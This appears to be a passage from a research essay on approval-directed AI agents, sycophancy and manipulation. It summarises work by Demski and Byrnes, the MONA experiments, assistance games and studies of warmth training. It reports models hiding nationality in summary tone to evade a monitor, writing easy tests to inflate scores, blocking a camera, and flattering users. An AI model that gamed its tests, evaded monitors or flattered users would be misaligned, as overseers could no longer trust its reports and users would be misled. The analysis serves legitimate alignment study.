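The requirement to consider each action at length matters because first impressions can reward flattery. The café owner gave flattery 8 out of 10 because she rated it as soon as she read it. An agent that followed her first impressions would call her plan brilliant even if it had no interest in manipulating her. After a few hours with a spreadsheet, she might notice the missing wages and give flattery a 1.

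In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) explains why an approval-directed agent has less reason to manipulate people. He starts with wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. An agent that tries to maximise future reward will do this if it can. Developers can prevent it by having the agent judge plans by its present goals, which give tampering no value. Demski calls this the easy problem. The hard problem arises when the goal depends on a person's judgement, because the agent can then tamper with the person instead. An approval-directed agent avoids this by asking what the person thinks of the action now.

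The table applies the contrast to the café owner, who has a 50% chance of learning about the wages unless the adviser interferes. The first column of numbers shows the average ratings calculated earlier. The second shows invented ratings for each plan, assuming she understood all of it, including its purpose, before the adviser acted.

| Plan | Average rating afterwards | Rating of the plan now |
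|---|---|---|
| Tell her about the wages | 6.0 | 8 |
| Flatter her | 4.5 | 1 |
| Flatter her and put her off seeing an accountant | 7.3 | 0 |

An agent that maximises her later rating will keep her away from the accountant, but an agent that follows her present standards will tell her about the wages.

Developers could instead try to punish every trick, but they would have to think of the tricks first. In Demski's example, a system learns to recognise successful bridge-building through a camera, so it could succeed by playing a video of a bridge in front of the lens. Developers could train it to reject videos, but it might find another way to fool itself as it became more capable. Judging plans by the present standard doesn't prevent this if that standard applies only to camera images, because the video still passes. Demski considers applying the standard to the system's model of the world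 instead, which would show that there was no real bridge. Even then, the system might learn that building a bridge means whatever people labelled that way in its training examples.

Demski recognises that it is difficult to give the agent a model of human judgement that its developers can trust, and to make it competitive with agents that plan ahead for results.

### Alex and the Hugh he imagines

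Byrnes thinks human pride already works somewhat like this. In an example from *Act-based approval-directed agents*, a man called Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and thinks of a way to trick him into believing that Alex is honest.

If the trick worked, Hugh would be impressed. But while Alex is considering it, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the trick itself. Since imagined disapproval can produce real negative reward, the plan feels bad immediately. Alex therefore has a reason to reject it even if he is sure that Hugh would never find out.

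The imagined judge doesn't have to be someone Alex could deceive. Byrnes points out that people can take pride in living as Jesus or a cartoon character would want them to. He also believes that some people occasionally stay true to their self-image even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. He doesn't claim this is common, but one person doing it would show that a brain can work this way.

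Hugh's imagined disapproval is only one influence on Alex, and a strong enough temptation could outweigh it. The example also depends on Alex believing that Hugh values honesty. If Alex thought Hugh admired successful liars, the same process would make him proud of lying.

Research on pride supports part of this account. In a news report by Estrada, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer calls pride an "internal reward" for acts that make others value us. His colleague Leda Cosmides adds that people need to know what brings approval before they act. This fits Byrnes's idea that imagined approval influences a choice in advance.

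However, accurately predicting what others will value could serve the desire for praise just as well as the desire to deserve it, which Smith treated as distinct. UC Santa Barbara reports that Japanese participants' pride closely tracked the evaluations of people in Japan and several other countries. To separate the two desires, researchers would need to study situations in which the honest act differs from the admired one.

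### When the imagined judge is wrong

An AGI could not ask a person about every plan. Byrnes notes that people consider several plans a second, and he expects an AGI to need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AGI would therefore have to use a learned substitute for Hugh. If the substitute wrongly predicted that Hugh wanted to be spared bad news, the AGI would withhold it, thinking he approved.

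Such errors are more dangerous when the agent searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, since it may find one that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstood it. Christiano suggests making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed as well. The agent would then not look for flaws in Hugh's judgement, because Hugh wouldn't approve of that search. But this protection also depends on an accurate model of what Hugh would approve of.

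A second problem is that Hugh may not understand a plan at all. Byrnes imagines an AGI doing nanotechnology research that wants to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase that means nothing to Hugh. The AGI could abandon the idea and become less useful, or guess what he would think if he understood it. A reader suggested rewarding the AGI for explanations that a simulated Hugh could follow. That might help, but Wen and colleagues trained language models that learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and the AGI could learn to do the same with its explanations.

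Another reader asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what was good. If Hugh is dead or fictional, he can't tell Alex that Alex has misunderstood him. Byrnes replied that he studies this part of human psychology to learn how motivation works, and was not proposing to copy it directly. The Wright brothers similarly learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like a bird.

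His reply leaves the problem open. A judge's real reactions can correct the agent's idea of her, but wanting good reactions gives the agent a reason to manipulate her. An agent that only imagines its judge can't manipulate her, but it also gets no correction from her.

### Replacing results with foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that uses approval without rewarding an agent for influencing later judgements. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is myopic because training adjusts each step without counting the rewards from later steps. An overseer supplies the foresight by estimating how useful the step will be:

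ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected rewards from later steps

MONA: reward now + overseer's estimate of later usefulness

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the result. Suppose the café adviser gets 5 points today whether it recommends an accountant or discourages the owner from hiring one. Next month, it will get 4 points if she has seen the accountant and 8 if she hasn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours discouraging her, by 13 points to 9. Under MONA, next month's rating doesn't count. If the overseer adds 3 points for recommending an accountant and subtracts 3 for discouraging her, the recommendation gets 8 points and the discouragement gets 2.

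The researchers used three artificial settings where cheating took more than one step. In one, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

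With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances, then used the tone to make its decision. When the researchers switched the nationalities and nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as it could without using nationality, and switching nationalities made little difference.

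In another setting, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, so its measured score rose while its programs did badly on the researchers' tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

In the third setting, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the round when it saw the box go in. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera and push in a second box. A fully myopic agent with good approval did the intended task.

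In the loan setting, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decisions that a separate, unchanging model made after reading the summaries. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, this time to influence the other model. MONA therefore works only if approval depends on whether a step looks sensible in advance, not on what the step achieves.

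This conflicts with the hindsight training that Liang and colleagues used to make shop assistants more honest. Showing the café owner the outcome makes today's flattery less rewarding, but it could give an agent that plans ahead a reason to control the outcome she sees. Judging by foresight removes that reason but leaves today's flattery just as rewarding, because flattery takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, note that the agent can still benefit from misleading the overseer about its current step, and recommend combining MONA with other methods.

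One drawback of MONA is that an agent may miss an excellent strategy because its overseer can't see why it would work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they judged the risks too limited to justify this drawback.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers designed the approval, but a practical system would probably have to learn what its overseer approves of. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the camera setting. The table compares his best learned-overseer result with results that Farquhar and colleagues had released.

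| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval didn't cheat, but it usually failed at the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most of his configurations only once. The agent may have been honest only because it hadn't learned enough to cheat.

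MONA removes a reward for manipulating later judgements but, unlike pride, it doesn't make the agent want to deserve approval. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might still cheat over several steps if it had acquired a motive elsewhere.

### Whether pride survives without scrutiny

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's imaginary optimist looks more closely at Byrnes's own feelings to test the pessimist's claim that only the risk of getting caught keeps people honest. Byrnes worries about someone catching him in a lie even when that person wouldn't mind much. Yet publicly disagreeing with someone hardly bothers him, even if they will think less of him, as long as he is confident that he is right.

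If the optimist were mainly afraid of disapproval, the disagreement should bother him more. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears falling short of that standard. This is a good argument that pride can be more than a fear of exposure, but it relies on one person's introspection, and Byrnes describes himself as more scrupulous about honesty than average.

The optimist also thinks fear of exposure would be a poor substitute for pride, because a ruthless AGI that feared getting caught would just wait until it had a better plan.

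Elsewhere in the dialogue, the pessimist makes a more moderate claim: pride may survive without constant scrutiny but still need some, because people can go badly wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist suggests finding out why people need this scrutiny and building an AGI that doesn't. The pessimist doubts that this is possible, because an AGI's understanding of the world would keep changing after it stopped learning from people's reactions, and its old standards might lose their meaning. The optimist doesn't answer this objection.

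The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about gradual change. An AGI might refuse to deceive anyone but slowly change what people consider deceptive. For example, an adviser could soften its criticism a little each year until café owners considered it ordinary tact to say nothing about a missing cost. The optimist argues that an AGI proud of its honesty could notice this pattern and object to it. Human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful AGI could plan ahead. The pessimist replies that nothing guarantees the AGI's concern about the distant future will outweigh what it wants now.

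Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives could survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. The optimist has shown that the pessimist's outcome isn't inevitable, but the pessimist's request for real scrutiny is still reasonable, because we can't tell from human examples how pride would affect the behaviour of an agent that nobody could catch.

### Two routes to a virtue

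Byrnes describes two ways a person could come to take pride in something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, people Bob admires love wine. He enjoys their approval when he talks about wine, and later feels proud when he imagines their approval. In the "desire-first" route, Bob already loves the taste. He comes to admire people who are excited about wine, and then becomes proud of being like them.

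The person-first route is simpler, but Byrnes thinks it would tend to give an AGI an ordinary drive for status, because seeming honest could win Hugh's approval more reliably than being honest.

Choosing a virtue such as helpfulness doesn't necessarily solve this. Byrnes argues that an AGI proud of being helpful in the usual sense could still be sycophantic, because people don't usually think it kind to keep pressing someone who is wrong. The café adviser might mention the wages once, see that the owner was upset, drop the subject, and still be proud of how helpful it was. Communal narcissism is a more extreme example, since people high in it see themselves as exceptionally helpful but aren't more helpful than others.

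For the desire-first route, Byrnes proposes starting with a dislike of confusion and a love of understanding. An adviser with these desires would be bothered that the café's costs didn't add up and pleased to discover why. It might come to admire people who explain things clearly and take pride in doing the same. It would then have a reason to tell the owner about the wages even if she wanted praise.

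The difficult step is going from wanting to understand something to wanting to share it honestly. Almost any capable agent can use knowledge, including one that intends to deceive people. Byrnes once explained the step partly by people's mistaken assumption that others share their interests, but a very intelligent AGI would probably correct that mistake. He now suspects that thoughts about one's own enjoyment and thoughts about other people affect each other without depending on a false belief. He is unsure how this works and considers it an important question to settle.

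Byrnes's pessimist calls the arrangement terrifyingly convoluted, while his optimist hopes it is a special case of something simpler. Byrnes prefers this route but acknowledges that it may appeal to him because it resembles his own temperament. He would also have the AGI keep some desire for real people's approval, because he thinks this encourages respect for what they want. The route might therefore weaken the incentive to flatter without removing it.

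### Authentic and hubristic pride

People high in narcissism can be very proud, so pride alone isn't evidence of honesty. *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023) divides the emotion into two facets. Authentic pride is a feeling of accomplishment, such as the satisfaction of solving a hard problem. Hubristic pride is closer to arrogance or a sense of superiority.

Hubristic pride is the more obvious match for narcissism, partly because their definitions overlap. Arrogance is one of the nine criteria for NPD, and feeling superior is part of grandiose narcissism. A correlation between questionnaires about the two could therefore reflect similar questions rather than one causing the other. Asking people whether they feel arrogant is also unreliable. Someone may say yes because others have accused him of boasting, and a narcissistic person may say no because he thinks his high opinion of himself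 is accurate.

Narcissistic people can also take pride in real accomplishments. The surgeon from the dinner table may have rescued a difficult operation and be right to feel proud, but we still don't know whether he would have taken the same care if nobody could ever hear about it. Authentic pride can accompany either of Smith's desires, because someone may work hard and succeed mainly to win praise.

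According to UC Santa Barbara, the researchers also suggest that pride is sometimes miscalibrated and gives people too strong a sense of entitlement. In Byrnes's example, this would mean that the Hugh in Alex's mind had become too easy to please. An AGI could have a motive to let its imagined judge become lenient, because imagined approval would be rewarding and a lenient judge would give more of it. The AGI could then feel proud of work that the real judge would reject.

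Observing what an AGI did when honesty was unpopular or would go unnoticed would be a better test than asking whether it took pride in being honest. It could pass by telling the café owner about the wages when she had asked only for encouragement, or by correcting a mistake in her accounts that she would never have found. Its developers would also need to compare its standards with the judgements of people who knew the facts, since an AGI can act sincerely on a mistaken idea of what deserves approval.

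## What adding concern for welfare would change

Pride might make an approval-driven agent honest, but it wouldn't make the agent care what happened to the café owner. A more obvious remedy is to reward the agent for her welfare as well as her approval. If the hypothesis is right, this should reduce flattery and manipulation. In the simplest case it does, but only if the welfare reward is large enough and isn't just a reward for making her feel good.

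### How much weight welfare needs

Suppose the café owner again rates the adviser's answer as soon as she reads it, and the adviser's reward is:

reward = approval + w × change in welfare

Here w is the weight the adviser gives a point of her welfare relative to a point of her approval. With the original figures, candid criticism scores 4 + 6w, leaving out the flaw scores 7 − w, and flattery scores 8 − 6w.

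| Weight on welfare (w) | Candid criticism | Leaving out the flaw | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Flattery wins when w is below 0.2, leaving out the flaw wins from 0.2 to about 0.43, and candour wins above that.

A little concern therefore changes the adviser's dishonesty from flattery to omission, and it takes more concern to make the adviser honest. At 0.3, it stops calling the plan brilliant and talks sensibly about the menu and the location, but never mentions the wages. The owner loses one point of welfare, compared with six under flattery. However, a developer who tested the adviser for excessive praise would find none and might think the problem was solved.

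The weight needed for honesty also depends on how much is at stake. Suppose the owner is about to buy an overpriced coffee machine. Each answer affects her welfare a tenth as much as before, but criticism stings just as much. An adviser with w = 0.5 would tell her the truth about the wages but flatter her about the machine. It would need a w of about 4.3 to be candid about both. Many people also tell white lies when little is at stake, but someone who consults an adviser every day could hear a lot of them.

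### Feeling better and being better off

This calculation assumes that programmers can put the owner's actual welfare into a reward function. Sympathy Reward instead responds to how she seems to feel, and flattery makes her feel good. Suppose her feelings on reading the answers are −3 for candid criticism, +2 for leaving out the flaw and +4 for flattery. If the adviser's reward is her approval plus w times these feelings, flattery earns 4 points more than candour when w is 0 and 11 more when w is 1, so more sympathy makes the adviser more likely to flatter her.

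It helps to separate four things that a designer might mean by "caring about the user":

| What the agent cares about | In the café example | Closest proposed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Present feeling | How she feels as she reads the answer | Sympathy Reward, or Approval Reward if the feeling is about the agent |
| Later feeling | How she feels next year | Sympathy Reward, in an agent that plans ahead |
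| Informed preference | What she would choose if she understood the plan | Considered approval, ratings with hindsight, or an assistance game |
| Welfare | How well her life goes | None directly |

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the long-term effects of chatbot use. Someone who is anxious or lonely may feel better as soon as they talk to a sympathetic chatbot, but doing so habitually can make them dependent on it and less able to tolerate disagreement. For people who already have a moderate social network, the same kind of companion can improve long-term well-being. Users show immediate relief in both cases, so the chatbot can't use that relief to tell which kind of person it is talking to.

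Later feelings also don't always reveal a loss, since a doctor could lose skill by using AI and feel fine throughout. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose use of AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise.

Even an informed preference may differ from welfare. The owner might know that the café will lose money and still want to run it for two years because her father dreamed of having one. Whether this would be good for her depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers dispute. Anderson and colleagues don't choose a theory, but define well-being by a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, not by momentary mood. They point out that a woman in labour may be in great pain and also extremely happy.

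Sympathy has other weaknesses as a guide to what people need. *Social drives 1* notes that a sympathetic person may want others to have what he would like himself. An adviser that hated confusion might give an exhausted owner a forty-page analysis. People can also manipulate someone who cares about their feelings by displaying the right ones. If the owner cried whenever the adviser mentioned costs, the adviser could learn to stop mentioning them.

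Programmers would also have to decide whose feelings the AGI should care about. Byrnes worries about an AGI that is indifferent to people, and about one that spends resources on the happiness of teddy bears. He is inclined to make it care specifically about people, and to rely on their own wish that animals be treated well. The choice among people matters too, because an adviser that sympathised only with the owner might solve her wage problem by underpaying the staff.

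### Forced pleasure

Byrnes argues that strong Sympathy Reward on its own would be dangerous even if programmers overcame these difficulties and built an AGI that read everyone's feelings accurately. The reward would make the AGI want a world in which people feel more pleasure and less suffering. A very capable planner would look for the most effective way to achieve this, which is unlikely to be ordinary human life. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines the AGI strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. It might also replace humanity with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

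People's objections wouldn't stop an agent that cares only about feelings. An objection would matter to it only as a sign of displeasure, and the drug would remove the displeasure.

Byrnes thinks human sympathy pulls weakly in the same direction. It gives people some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, to rescue someone from a struggle she finds meaningful, or to perform lobotomies, as doctors once did. Most people don't want to do such things, which he credits to the respect for norms that Approval Reward produces. He therefore wants to give an AGI the same reward that drives flattery in the hypothesis.

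The two rewards can also support each other. Byrnes suggests that people keep paying attention to a suffering friend partly because they enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, which is an effect of Approval Reward. But people give credit for visible concern, so an AGI could learn to display it. In Byrnes's example, Alice fails to solve Bob's problems but still wins praise because she sobs on live television that she couldn't do more.

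### How strong each reward should be

The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue argues that an intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should do something important without overriding everything else, since an extremely strong one makes the AGI force pleasure on everyone and an extremely weak one changes nothing. The pessimist replies that this argument isn't conclusive and doesn't help programmers who don't know the right setting. Byrnes concludes that the problem is not unsolvable in principle, but he leaves open what the setting should be.

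The optimist's argument shows that behaviour must change between the two extremes, but not that the behaviour in between is good. In the café example, the behaviour between flattery and candour was a less obvious kind of dishonesty.

For some agents, there may be no good setting. Suppose the adviser can also drug the owner into permanent bliss, and w is now the weight on her later feelings. Assume that for the three original answers, her later feelings match the welfare figures. The next table uses invented numbers for the disapproval and pleasure that drugging her would cause.

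| Approval for drugging her | Later feeling from the drug | Values of w at which candour wins |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | +50 | None |
| −30 | +50 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| −30 | +200 | None |

In the first row, the adviser flatters her when w is low, leaves out the flaw when w is between 0.2 and 0.33, and drugs her above that. With stronger disapproval, there is a range of w in which it tells her the truth, so Approval Reward can work as the counterweight Byrnes wants. But that range disappears when the adviser finds a better drug, so a balance that is safe for a weak agent may become unsafe once the agent has more options.

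In this calculation, a large enough benefit can always outweigh disapproval. Byrnes hopes that pride would have a stronger effect, so that an AGI that took pride in respecting people's wishes might never seriously consider the drug. His optimist also points out that people have both rewards and don't force one another into machines that simulate a happy life. The pessimist accepts this for the short term, but suspects that human culture is heading that way in the long run.

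### Treating approval as evidence

Another approach is to make the agent pursue the owner's goals and use her approval to work out what they are. Researchers call this an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant share one reward function. The person knows what the function rewards, and the assistant has to find out. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a simple version in which each round has three steps:

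1. The person, who has a private preference, takes an action.
2. The assistant sees her action and chooses its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the two actions and her preference.

Her smile is a reward in this game only if she wants to smile. If the assistant tricked her into smiling, it would gain nothing and would spoil its evidence about her goals.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the owner wants a café that lasts, and a 10% chance that she has already committed herself and mainly wants encouragement. If she wants a lasting café, candour is worth 6 to her and flattery −6. If she wants encouragement, candour is worth −3 and flattery 4. The assistant compliments the plan, she beams, and it must decide whether to mention the wages.

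How the assistant interprets her smile depends on how it thinks people behave. A realistic model might predict that 80% of owners who want a lasting café would smile at the compliment, because they haven't noticed the missing wages either. A naive model, in which people nearly always see through bad advice, might predict that only 5% of these owners would smile. Both models predict that 95% of owners who want encouragement would smile.

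| | Before the smile | After it, realistic model | After it, naive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she mainly wants encouragement | 10% | 12% | 68% |
| Expected value of candour | 5.1 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| Expected value of flattery | −5.0 | −4.8 | 0.8 |

With the realistic model, her smile hardly changes anything, and the assistant tells her about the wages. With the naive model, it flatters her while sincerely trying to help.

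In assistance games generally, what an assistant learns from an action depends on its whole model of how the person acts under different goals, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains. The person also has a reason to think about what the assistant believes. For example, an owner who wanted honesty could make this clear by asking for the three worst problems with her plan. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for mistakes by treating people's choices as noisy messages about what they want, but its basic model assumes the assistant already knows how noisy they are.

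*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises two further objections. The first is that assistance games treat a person's goals as unknown but consistent. The owner may be torn between the café and time with her children, with no settled view of how to weigh them. The second is that the assistant may change her circumstances so much that what it learned about her goals no longer applies. If it learned them while she was an employee, it could misjudge what she wants once she runs a business.

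According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons in a small grid world, while its own environment has around 10⁴⁰⁰. That is a large technical advance, but researchers still have to define the range of possible goals in advance, which is harder to do for someone's reasons for opening a café. Even an assistant that identified those goals perfectly would still serve what the person wanted, which might be bad for them.

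### Training for long-term well-being

Current proposals aim to reward language models for something closer to welfare. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. The well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would therefore learn from what happens after a conversation ends.

They give the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in her. Each time, the assistant tells her that the person is probably just busy. Any one of these answers may be reasonable, but over several weeks they can delay an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single answer would penalise this. Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals that might, from cheapest to most expensive:

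1. Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or comforting her without endorsing her view.
2. Train a second model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and reward the assistant according to the prediction.
3. Compare whole conversations, and favour those that people later regretted less.

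The first signal mostly measures the assistant's manner, so a model could learn to sound like a good coach without being one. The second depends on the predictor, and intensive training could teach the assistant to produce whatever the predictor overrates. The third comes closest to measuring welfare, but it takes time and requires people to report back. Like hindsight feedback, it would give an agent that plans ahead a reason to influence what people report.

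To measure welfare, the researchers suggest follow-up surveys after days or weeks, including established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would first use the surveys to evaluate models, and use them for training only once the measures had proved valid. Because such questionnaires record how people judge their own lives, someone whose chatbot had persuaded her that she didn't need friends might still score well.

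Critics could object that follow-ups are noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and want it to be minimal and voluntary. They reply that companies already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement, without auditing the long-term effects. Critics could also object that a well-being mode would impose its designers' values. The researchers concede that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults and labels. They also propose limits on harm to third parties, which would matter to the café's staff.

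The paper argues for a research programme but doesn't test a trained model. The experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which hindsight made shop assistants more honest, is still the closest to a test of rewarding results for the user.

### Whether a caring manner brings honesty

A model can sound caring without any reward for welfare, and developers often train chatbots to sound that way. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this training affects chatbots' answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer style, telling it to keep the facts the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models factual and medical questions with known answers.

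The warm models made more mistakes than the originals, especially when the user was sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from human writing that warm people soften hard truths, or that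 human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, and included a version with the original replies. Training on the original replies often did as much damage as training on the warm ones. For example, a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test fell from 0.82 to 0.55 with the original replies and to 0.59 with the warm ones. They conclude that the main problem was training on conversations that differed too much from the test questions.

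The two results may be compatible, because the cold-style comparison used larger models and small models may lose more ability from any retraining. Shi and colleagues' other experiment also gives some support to the concern about warmth. They trained the models on examples that matched the tests more closely, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to the subject, such as firm for correcting users and warm for emotional support. One test checked whether a model under pressure contradicted beliefs it had expressed elsewhere, with higher scores meaning more honesty.

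| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered all three models' honesty scores but hardly changed their scores on a separate test of truthfulness. That would fit training that left the models' knowledge intact but made them less likely to state it. However, the honesty test had only 125 questions, and its scores were erratic in the first experiment, where Qwen's score doubled after every kind of training.

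Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a model directly for empathy. Its replies became more empathetic, but the model became less honest about its beliefs, worse at recalling facts and slightly more sycophantic. This was a single preliminary run on one model. The reward was for expressing empathy, so neither this run nor the warmth training tests what would happen if a model were rewarded for how well users' lives went.

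Removing warmth can cause its own problems. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations, some of which called for resisting the user's view and others for giving support the user deserved. The models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them then failed more often to give deserved support, and about half of these new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth had this effect on two of the four models tested.
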